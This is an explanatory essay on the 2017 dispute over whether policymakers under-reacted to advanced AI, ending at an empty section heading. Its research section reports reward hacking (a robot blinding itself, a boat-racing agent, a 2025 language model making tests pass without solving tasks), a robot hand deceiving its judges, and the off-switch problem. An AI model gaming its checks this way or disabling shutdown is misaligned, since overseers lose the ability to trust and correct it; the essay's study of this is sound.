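# Are policymakers and technology leaders under-reacting to advanced AI? The arguments for and against raising the alarm early

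## What was at issue in 2017

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that usually take human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a game. Most people in the field want to make useful tools. But since the 1960s some have also asked what would happen if machines could out-think people about nearly everything, and whether people would still be in charge.

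In 2017 that question became a public dispute. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments and technology companies took advanced AI too lightly. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and the law professor Ryan Calo replied variously that the warnings were premature, distracting or harmful.

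People on both sides tended to conflate the question of whether the danger is real with the question of whether it does any good to warn of it early, before anyone can demonstrate it. Someone may think the danger is real and still fear that loud warnings will only draw more money into building advanced AI, or think it is remote and still favour modest preparation.

### What AI could and could not do

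The most famous result of the period came from Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in all three games.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an Obama White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, states that the best program's error rate in a standard image-recognition contest fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. People get about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong. The Council noted that the pace of progress had surprised AI experts. It also noted that researchers could make images that look like random noise to a person but that image-labelling programs would identify, with high confidence, as particular objects.

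Conversation was still hard for machines. Amazon ran a 2.5-million-dollar contest, the Alexa Prize, in which university teams wrote programs that chatted with users of its voice assistant about topics such as sport, politics and films. The target was a coherent and engaging conversation of 20 minutes. Users knew they were talking to a machine, so the programs did not have to pass for human. Even so, in *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first year, Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018) expected the target to take several years. The 2017 winner, Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final and scored 3.17 out of 5 with the judges, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020). The next year's winner, from a different team, did no better (9 minutes 59 seconds and 3.1), though Amazon used more judges, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

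Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist behind a new index of progress in AI, and his group found that image and speech recognition were close to human level or past it. But Shoham told Stanford News that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old (*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, 2017).

An observer in 2017 could reasonably draw either lesson. A fall from 26 per cent to 3.5 per cent in four years ought to make anyone less confident about predicting the next ten. But each success was on a single kind of task, and the Council judged that decades of attempts to extend such successes more broadly had made little progress.

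### The vocabulary

Narrow AI handles one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The Council defined AGI slightly more strictly, as a system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Small differences like this matter a good deal in predictions of when AGI will arrive.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One imagined route to it is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and machines quickly surpass people. The Council thought it far from certain that such an explosion was possible, and mentioned a gradual rise past human level as another plausible route.

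An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them, but not a war or pandemic, however terrible, from which civilisation recovers.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. This is hard because the designer has to express the goal in a form that a machine can optimise, and usually leaves something out. The Council borrowed an example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Such a mistake involves no malice and, in a cleaning robot, little danger. The worry about superintelligence is that the same kind of mistake could occur in a system that people can no longer correct.

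By 2016 the idea already had some currency outside the circle of the worried. When the White House asked the public for comments on AI that summer, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote about keeping systems aligned with their users' values. So did Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in a submission that otherwise described most AI researchers as sceptical about superintelligence. Both texts appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

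### What would count as under-reacting

"Reaction" covers at least four things, which an observer can measure separately. Belief is how likely a leader thinks the danger is and when they expect it. Attention is the time leaders give it in speeches, hearings and meetings. Resources are money and trained staff. Binding action means enforceable laws, treaties and rules. A minister may be convinced of the danger and do nothing, and a legislature can hold hearings for years without passing a bill. Spending is especially easy to misread, since a government that spends heavily on AI may spend hardly any of that money on safety.

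Whether a reaction is too small depends on the probability of the danger, the stakes and the lead time. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. On a simple expected-value calculation, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. For illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 gives an expected toll of 7.5 million deaths, and a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 750,000 lives in expectation. People who think the danger improbable can therefore still think it urgent. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has measured *p*, and that *r* may be zero, or negative if the precaution backfires.

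Whether work on a danger can wait depends on how far off the danger is and how long it will take to fix, and people most often leave out the second. Work can wait if the danger is forty years off and takes five years to fix, but not if it is twenty years off and takes twenty years to fix. The Council reported, in a passage about research funding, that major advances in computer science had often needed 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for making AI safe took as long, and AGI were 20 years away, there would be five years to spare. So "decades away" does not by itself justify waiting. It does not justify hurrying either, because early work on machines that nobody yet knows how to build may address the wrong problem.

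### The White House report of October 2016

The Council's report is the best single record of what a well-informed government thought just before the dispute began. In the cover letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The Council endorsed what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

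The Council's reasoning was better than that sentence suggests. It argued that in the near to medium term the right policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Council thought prudence called for some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but that this possibility should not be the main driver of policy.

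The reaction was uneven across its four parts. The belief was that AGI was far off. The attention was considerable, with five public workshops, 161 written responses, and a recommendation that a standing subcommittee track milestones and report on them to senior officials. The resources came to about $1.1 billion in 2015 for unclassified research and development on AI-related technologies of every kind, not for safety. Binding action concerned products such as drones, while the Council only asked companies to keep the government informed about progress toward AGI.

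MIRI, which was among the organisations most worried about AI, called the report very promising because it acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research. Some of those who had written in wanted officials to say less. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked them not to use alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, thought that exaggerated optimism and exaggerated pessimism about AI were both harmful. He warned that people who overestimated its abilities were bound to be disappointed and might then turn against AI research.

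One weakness in the Council's position is that the "same policies either way" argument works only if the distant danger requires nothing that present problems don't also require. An international agreement on superintelligence, for example, might take many years to negotiate, and a privacy scandal would not prompt anyone to start negotiating one.

The other weak point is the forecast. Holdren and Smith thought human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036, but the Council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave it at least even odds by 2040. These views don't strictly contradict each other, but they are in tension. The Council also acknowledged that expert opinion on when AGI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that technology forecasts more than ten years out had rarely been more accurate than coin-flips. That should have made everyone less confident,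 including Holdren and Smith, who wrote the cover letter.

In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quoted, Obama suggested that if general intelligence arrived over three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out". That would work only if people could recognize the signs and still had enough time to act.

### Mnuchin and Summers

The next administration's best-known remark on the subject came on 24 March 2017, when Mike Allen of the news site Axios interviewed Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's new treasury secretary. Mnuchin said that AI taking over American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen", according to GeekWire's transcript of the exchange. Allen suggested it might be seven years away, but Mnuchin thought it was 50 or 100. Axios reported in *Mnuchin* (2017) that he was not at all worried about robots displacing people in the near future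 and was optimistic.

This was a strange thing for a finance minister to say in 2017. Three months earlier, the Obama White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) had warned that automation would disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. Although estimates of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 9 to 47 per cent, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary Says One of the Top Threats to US Jobs* (Nextgov), none of them was for the 2060s.

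Lawrence Summers, who had held Mnuchin's post under Bill Clinton, replied three days later, comparing the remark to climate change denial and creationism (Summers, 2017). He granted that economists could argue about whether technology destroys more jobs than it creates. But he rejected Mnuchin's timeline, arguing that driverless vehicles alone would affect millions of jobs within 15 years "even on conservative projections".

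Part of the disagreement was about what "AI" meant. Engadget noted in *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017) that Mnuchin considered self-driving cars to be just computers, not AI. After watching the video, Murray concluded in *Give Mnuchin a Break* (2017) that the secretary had meant human-like general intelligence, which many experts did place 50 or more years away. In *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Problems* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong also thought that Mnuchin had drawn the issue narrowly and that the two men differed mostly in emphasis. Mnuchin gave a similar explanation to a House committee on 24 May. According to Axios's *Wednesday's economy stories* (2017), he testified that he had been thinking of something like R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, and that he was "fully aware" that AI would affect jobs.

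People who accuse leaders of under-reacting to AI sometimes cite Mnuchin's remark, but he was talking about jobs, not catastrophe. Summers's reply was also about jobs, and he did not support slowing AI down. In April he told David Brancaccio (2017) of the radio programme *Marketplace* that enlarging the pie and then sharing it fairly was the better strategy. The episode is decent evidence that a senior official had given automation little thought, but it proves almost nothing about AGI. If Murray read Mnuchin correctly, his estimate of 50 to 100 years fell within the range of expert opinion that Obama's advisers had reported.

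### The year's main statements

- **January:** Researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California, at the invitation of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and endorsed 23 principles. One asks for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.
- **24 and 27 March:** Mnuchin made his remark and Summers replied.
- **15 July:** Musk urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before disaster struck.
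- **23 July:** Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible.
- **August:** Calo published a primer on AI policy, and Tegmark his book *Life 3.0*.
- **1 September:** Etzioni rejected Musk's alarm in the *New York Times* and proposed three rules for AI systems.
- **7 September:** Brooks published an essay on seven common errors in predictions about AI.
- **13 October:** Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence".
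- **6 November:** Hawking told a technology conference in Lisbon that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation.
- **November:** Russell appeared at the end of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones that campaigners showed at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

Musk, Russell and others who wanted early action argued that precautions take so long that people must begin them before anyone can show the danger. Zuckerberg, Brooks and Etzioni thought AGI was too distant or too poorly understood for such warnings to be a sensible guide to policy. Calo complained that existential risk drew attention away from the harm AI already does through biased decisions, surveillance and other means. Other critics feared that the warnings would speed up the development of advanced AI by advertising its power to investors and rival states. Yudkowsky argued that there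 would never be a clear signal that it was time to act. If he was right, this undercut Obama's expectation that later generations would see AGI coming.

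## The case for acting before the danger can be shown

The people who wanted early action in 2017 seldom set out their argument in steps, and most of them dwelt on only one or two. Assembled from their speeches and writings, it goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may do harm on the scale of a whole civilisation.
2. Laws, institutions and technical safeguards against that harm will take years or decades to prepare.
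3. Governments normally regulate a technology only after it has hurt people.
4. This harm may be irreversible, in which case nobody will get the chance to learn from it.
5. People can do something useful now, before advanced AI exists.

Therefore preparation has to begin before anyone can demonstrate the danger.

The argument includes no date for AGI and no claim that catastrophe is likely. But it depends on the fifth premise, which its supporters usually left unstated and which is the easiest to doubt. If nothing people did in 2017 could have helped, the other four premises gave no reason to act then.

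### What Musk told the governors

Musk spoke mainly about how governments regulate. On 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk answered that robots would do everything better than people, but he worried more that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He kept sounding the alarm, but he thought people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed "so ethereal".

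Musk argued that regulation usually comes about when many bad things happen and the public protests. Many years later, the government sets up an agency over the objections of companies that dislike taking orders. He thought society could live with this process for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. With AI, he argued, a government that waited to react would be too late.

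American history mostly supports his claim about the order of events. A poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people in 1937, and Congress passed a new drug safety law in 1938. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958. Cars killed Americans for more than sixty years before federal safety standards arrived in 1966. In the first two cases, though, Congress acted within about two years of the disaster, so most of the delay was the wait for a disaster to happen.

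The third premise has a good counterexample, so it is a tendency and not a law. In 1974 biologists voluntarily halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976, all before anyone had been harmed. (Tegmark's institute held its 2017 meeting on AI at the same place.) The biologists had an advantage, though, because few laboratories could do the work and many of the biologists relied on public money. Neither was true of AI companies in 2017.

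Musk had a second argument, about competition, that doesn't depend on the lag in regulation. He argued that a company that believes its rival is racing to build AI has to race too, even if its executives fully share his fears, or the rival will crush it. Only a regulator can tell every company at once to "just pause and make sure this is safe" (quoted in Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk’*).

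Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Musk how leaders should address something so large. Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was surprised that anyone would want rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that people told of a colourless, odourless, explosive gas would want to ban it, and would then have no natural gas. Musk replied, in the transcript published by The Singju Post, that the first job was to "gain insight". He said the government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, have it find out what AI companies were doing, and only then write rules for public safety. GeekWire reported that he wanted the agency set up at once. He added that when companies protested that the work would move to China, governors should remember that Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation regulators.

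This was a decent answer to Ducey, since an agency that only gathers information doesn't ban anything. But Musk undercut it slightly by telling the governors what the agency would find. He said that once people were aware, they would be "extremely afraid", "as they should be".

Hickenlooper came away persuaded. He said in Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that he had spent more time thinking about this than about anything else at the meeting. He also argued for acting early because once an industry exists, regulating it means taking something away from somebody who already has it. Together, he and Ducey had restated a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing. By the time they know,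 changing it has become expensive. An agency that collects information is a sensible response because it helps policymakers learn sooner without committing them to particular rules. But it doesn't solve Hickenlooper's problem, because the industry keeps growing while the agency studies it.

Musk softened his position within three weeks. On a Tesla earnings call, he distinguished insight from oversight and said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, which he thought would bring great benefits. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full. Musk complained of "straw man" versions of his view, and he had never asked for a ban. But he had told the governors that companies should go ahead only when regulators were convinced that it was safe, and otherwise slow down. That amounts to requiring a licence, which is a much stronger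 measure than a study and the one that would have addressed his worry about racing.

Musk's example of the danger was better than the killer robots. An AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio could buy defence stocks, bet against consumer goods and then start a war, by hacking an airline's computers to send a passenger jet over a combat zone and tipping off the soldiers below that an enemy aircraft was coming. Musk stressed that he was making this up. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, told the same radio network that people were projecting when they imagined robots taking over, because the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and not from intelligence. That is a fair reply to the Terminator films, but the AI in Musk's story starts a war to raise the portfolio's value, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

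KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* noted that some critics thought Musk was trying to improve his public image. He also had a stake in AI companies. His sense of timing is open to doubt too, since in the same conversation he predicted that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years, and with less than a year left, that isn't close to happening. His case for regulation can still hold, because it doesn't depend on his motives or on when the danger arrives.

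### Aliens in thirty to fifty years

Stuart Russell's argument was about lead time. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig, which became the standard one in the field, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". By 2013 he had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls a talk he gave in London in November 2013, in which he asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. Russell said that there would be pandemonium, yet the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

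Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the same comparison in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They complained that little serious research was happening outside a handful of non-profit institutes. Yudkowsky retold the comparison in 2017, with the aliens thirty years away.

The comparison illustrates why a distant date is no excuse for waiting. But people who receive such a message know that somebody is coming and roughly when, whereas in 2017 nobody knew whether or when superintelligence would arrive. A closer comparison would be a faint signal that some astronomers take for a message and others for noise. Most people would still want someone to investigate it, but few would want the whole world to mobilize in response.

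Russell himself pointed out another difference, that people have some say over AI and none over aliens. Preparation can therefore do more good, but the builders might also stop or change course, which makes a late start less dangerous than it would be with a spaceship. How much less dangerous depends on whether they would stop, and Musk's point about competition is a reason to doubt that they would.

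Russell used a story from physics to answer people who thought AGI was too far off to matter. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about it in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell described the problem as going from impossible to "essentially solved" in under 24 hours.

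"Essentially solved" is too strong, because Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists discovered uranium fission only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. The story is also a single case, which Russell picked because the expert was wrong, and there must be many forgotten cases in which the expert said "impossible" and was right. It does show that an eminent scientist's confidence is weak evidence about a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. Russell concluded only that it was prudent to prepare for success in AI, which he thought quite unlikely within the next few years and not certain ever to come.

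### Hawking, Tegmark and a different danger

Hawking's Lisbon speech covered both the potential benefits and the dangers of AI. *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017) reported that he hoped AI might eradicate disease, end poverty and repair damage to the planet. UPI (2017), like much of the press, led with the phrase "worst event". Hawking warned that failing to prepare for AI could lead to powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption. All three could happen without a machine that is smarter than people.

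The Asilomar principles express a similar idea. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent of attendees agreed with it. One is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Another is that developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. LeCun, Musk and Hawking all signed, so the agreement was wide, but the wording didn't commit anyone to very much. The principles call for planning for catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact", which means a great deal of planning to someone who puts the chance at ten per cent and almost none to someone who puts it at one in a billion.

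Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is more a survey of possible futures than a forecast. He tried to shift attention from the evil robots of films to the alignment problem, and wrote that the real risk from AGI "isn't malice but competence" in pursuit of the wrong goals.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed Tegmark's book for the *Guardian*, and Gulf News also ran the review as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He agreed with Tegmark that politicians were unprepared. AI had not been a major subject in any election campaign, and most parties and voters seemed to have no opinion about it. But Harari thought Tegmark had paid too little attention to the combination of AI and biotechnology. He argued that long before superintelligence, fairly crude programs would be able to predict people's feelings, manipulate their desires and make choices for them. He called one version of this "apocalypse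 by shopping", and argued that elections and free markets would lose their point, since both assume that people know what they want better than anyone else does.

If Harari is right, there is less reason to act on theory alone, because the danger he describes develops gradually and leaves evidence along the way. But the response to that evidence would have to come through elections, which he expected manipulation to weaken. He was pessimistic about politics anyway, writing that governments could barely make decisions on a scale of decades, while Tegmark was asking about millennia.

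In her campaign memoir, *What Happened* (2017), Hillary Clinton wrote that she came home from every trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff lived in fear that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added, and said that policymakers needed to keep up with technology instead of always playing catch-up. She proposed nothing specific, and she was writing after she had lost. But fear of sounding ridiculous seems to have kept her quiet, so anyone judging by her campaign speeches would have underestimated her concern.

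### Recognising a Cassandra

To act before harm occurs, officials need a way to tell good warnings from bad ones. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy, another veteran of the National Security Council, offered one in *Warnings* (2017). They called the neglected expert a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. They scored each case on the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning, and the critics. The criteria include whether the threatened event has happened before, whether responsibility is so spread out that nobody feels it, and whether the decision-makers settle for a half-measure that seems good enough.

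Clarke gave most weight to the person giving the warning. He told Big Think that a Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who works from data and has typically never predicted a disaster before. Speaking at MIT, he ruled out "any old person off the street saying the sky is falling", MIT News reported.

The book's chapter on AI treats Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra, though Clarke and Eddy left open whether he was one in an article drawn from the book. Yudkowsky fits the description poorly, because he is self-taught and holds no academic post. Russell fits it much better on expertise. Neither could be data-driven in Clarke's sense, because there were no superintelligent machines to collect data about. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, one of the book's examples, had studied the seals that failed.

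They were also careless about the subject. The article wrongly describes Hawking as a Nobel laureate. The book claims that nearly every expert believes an intelligence explosion will happen within seventy years, and that most expect it by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) objected that fewer than half of the experts predicted an intelligence explosion, and suggested that the authors had confused it with human-level AI. That seems right, since the 2040 date may well come from the survey that the Obama White House cited, which was about human-level AI.

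The same reviewer, a professional investor, also found it hard to tell good warnings from bad ones. Thousands of competent people warn that some company is about to fail, and he ignored most of them for that reason. When he tried the book's criteria on other cases, the answer was usually "maybe". Clarke and Eddy chose many of their examples after the disasters had happened, so they already knew who had been right. To test the criteria, someone would have to apply them to many warnings before the outcomes were known, including warnings that later came to nothing.

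Their practical proposal is less ambitious. Clarke asked in *Cultivating Cassandras* for a small group of officials from every cabinet agency to spot and pass on warnings from qualified experts. The reviewer doubted that the group would make much difference but thought it cheap enough to try. Musk had asked for something similar for AI alone, at least as a first step.

### Was there anything useful to do?

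A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask what anyone should have been working on in 2017. Two pieces of research from around that time partly answer the question.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, was mostly a list. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors named five ways in which a learning machine could go wrong by accident:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
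- **Reward hacking:** it gets its reward without doing the job, as when it blinds itself to the mess.
- **Oversight:** people can't afford to check everything it does.
- **Unsafe exploration:** it experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Unfamiliar settings:** habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments on each problem it described but reported none of its own. Evidence soon followed, and in December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and hitting targets, which scored more than finishing the race. Its scores were about 20 per cent higher than human players', even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. In 2017 DeepMind researchers built miniature test worlds for several of the problems, and two standard learning programs did badly in them.

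In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a far more capable language model, while learning to write software, had found ways to make the tests pass without solving the task. The 2016 list had identified this fault nearly nine years earlier, and no one has yet eliminated it.

The other piece of research produced a working method. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a program on goals that people can recognise but can't write down. The program tries things at random. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one each time. A second program learns to predict those choices by giving each clip a score *R*, on the assumption that

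P(person prefers A to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73 per cent. The first program then practises to get a high score, the person judges new clips, and the cycle repeats. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

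They also found a weakness in the method, which rewards whatever people approve of, even when that isn't what they want. In one experiment, a robot hand that had to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to the judges to be holding the ball.

Within five years, training from human feedback had become one of the main ways of controlling how language models behave. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and its rivals used it too. By any ordinary standard this was useful early safety work, though it also made chatbots much easier to sell, which is awkward for people who wanted AI to slow down. It is hard to say how much early alarm contributed. Bradley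 Knox and Peter Stone had trained a program to play *Tetris* from human feedback by 2009, and companies with a product to improve might well have developed the method without anyone worrying about extinction.

Much of the more theoretical work fared worse. In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues analysed the "off-switch game", in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. So a robot that is unsure what people want, and trusts their judgement, has a reason not to disable its off switch. The result is elegant, but it describes a machine that explicitly calculates the value of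 its options, and the language models that companies went on to build don't work like that.

MIRI worked on still more abstract questions, such as how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved. Its researchers published a much-admired answer in 2016, but as far as outsiders can tell, no frontier developer has used it to make a model safer. At the end of 2020, MIRI told its supporters that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

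The fifth premise therefore holds only in part. The work that lasted dealt with existing learning programs, whose faults researchers could reproduce, while attempts to reason about superintelligence from first principles mostly haven't found a use. This supports those who said in 2017 that it was too soon. But the lasting work was slow to produce results. The preference method took about five years to get from simulated backflips to a mass-market product, and reward hacking is still unsolved ten years after Amodei and his co-authors described it.

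Some of the preparation did not have to be technical. An office would not have needed a theory of superintelligence to track which companies were training the largest systems and what those systems could do, and Ducey's objection hardly applies to such an office.

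## The case that the warnings came too early

The best-known reply to Musk contained hardly any argument. In a live Facebook broadcast on 23 July 2017, eight days after the governors' meeting, Mark Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". Two days later, Musk answered on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted a cheerful message about AI in healthcare and driving, and mentioned a prize that a Facebook research paper had just won. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read the mention of the prize as a retort.

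Zuckerberg had one real point, that AI would prevent deaths, for instance in car crashes, and that people who argue against AI are arguing against those benefits. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell had answered a similar argument the year before in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity.

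Researchers made a better case than Zuckerberg did. They argued that nobody knew a method that would lead to AGI, and that outsiders mistook success at one task for general ability. They also argued that new machines spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, and that rules written before anyone understands a technology will be bad. These claims are separate, so someone could think AGI is close and still expect early rules to do harm.

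### No known method

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. The comparison, which he made in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, has been widely quoted. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to sentient machines and that they might take hundreds or thousands of years.

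Ng pointed out that almost all the value of deep learning, the technique behind the recent successes with images and speech, came from programs that learn from examples that people have labelled. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) added in *AI Dangers* that most of the world's data has no labels, that the successes were all on narrow tasks, and that no program was improving itself in the way an intelligence explosion would require. They granted that superintelligence was logically possible, but noted that many other disasters are too. In their view, people need an estimate of a threat's probability and some understanding of how it works before responding to it, and scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence.

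Rodney Brooks made a related argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). One of the errors he lists is assuming that a rapid trend will continue. His example is the storage that $400 bought in an iPod, which rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Once people could carry all their music and photographs, there was little reason to sell them more.

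Another error is to treat future technology as magic. Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who wouldn't know how it worked and so wouldn't know its limits. Newton might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he wouldn't guess that it needed recharging. Brooks thought people talked about AGI in the same way. Since nobody knew how to build it, they could credit it with any power, and no evidence could prove them wrong.

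This is a fair complaint about confident descriptions of what a superintelligence would do. But not knowing how to build something is also a poor reason to be confident that it is far away. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that AI was too immature for a credible risk assessment, yet they made one themselves when they wrote that the probability of superintelligence was exceedingly small in the foreseeable future. Brooks called the success of deep learning an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and said that no law determines how often such events happen. If so, he couldn't know that the next one was distant. In June 2017, three months before his essay, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

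In *Human Compatible*, Russell objected to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. He thought a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable.

### One task and general competence

People who heard that a machine had done a task credited it with everything that a human who did the same task would know. When a person correctly says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks pointed out that the image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer such questions.

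Ambiguous words made this worse. Brooks borrowed the phrase "suitcase words" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for words such as "learning" that cover many different things. A person who learns Go can cope with a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo could not, and engineers had to prepare a program for each new kind of problem. University press offices then announced that machines could "learn" without mentioning these limits.

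This was mostly right about AI in 2017, and it probably explains much of the public's alarm. It doesn't explain Russell's, since he had co-written the standard textbook and knew how narrow the programs were. He was worried about later systems. Brooks's example is also out of date, because current models can answer his Frisbee questions from the photograph. It is still a mistake, though, to infer from a model's success at one hard task that it will manage an easier one.

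Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, argued that AI would stay narrow because customers want systems for particular jobs and there is no advantage in building a universal one. He wrote that nobody was trying to build one, although DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly doing so. General models also turned out to be very good products, because a company can sell the same one to lawyers, programmers and schools.

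### Time to correct mistakes

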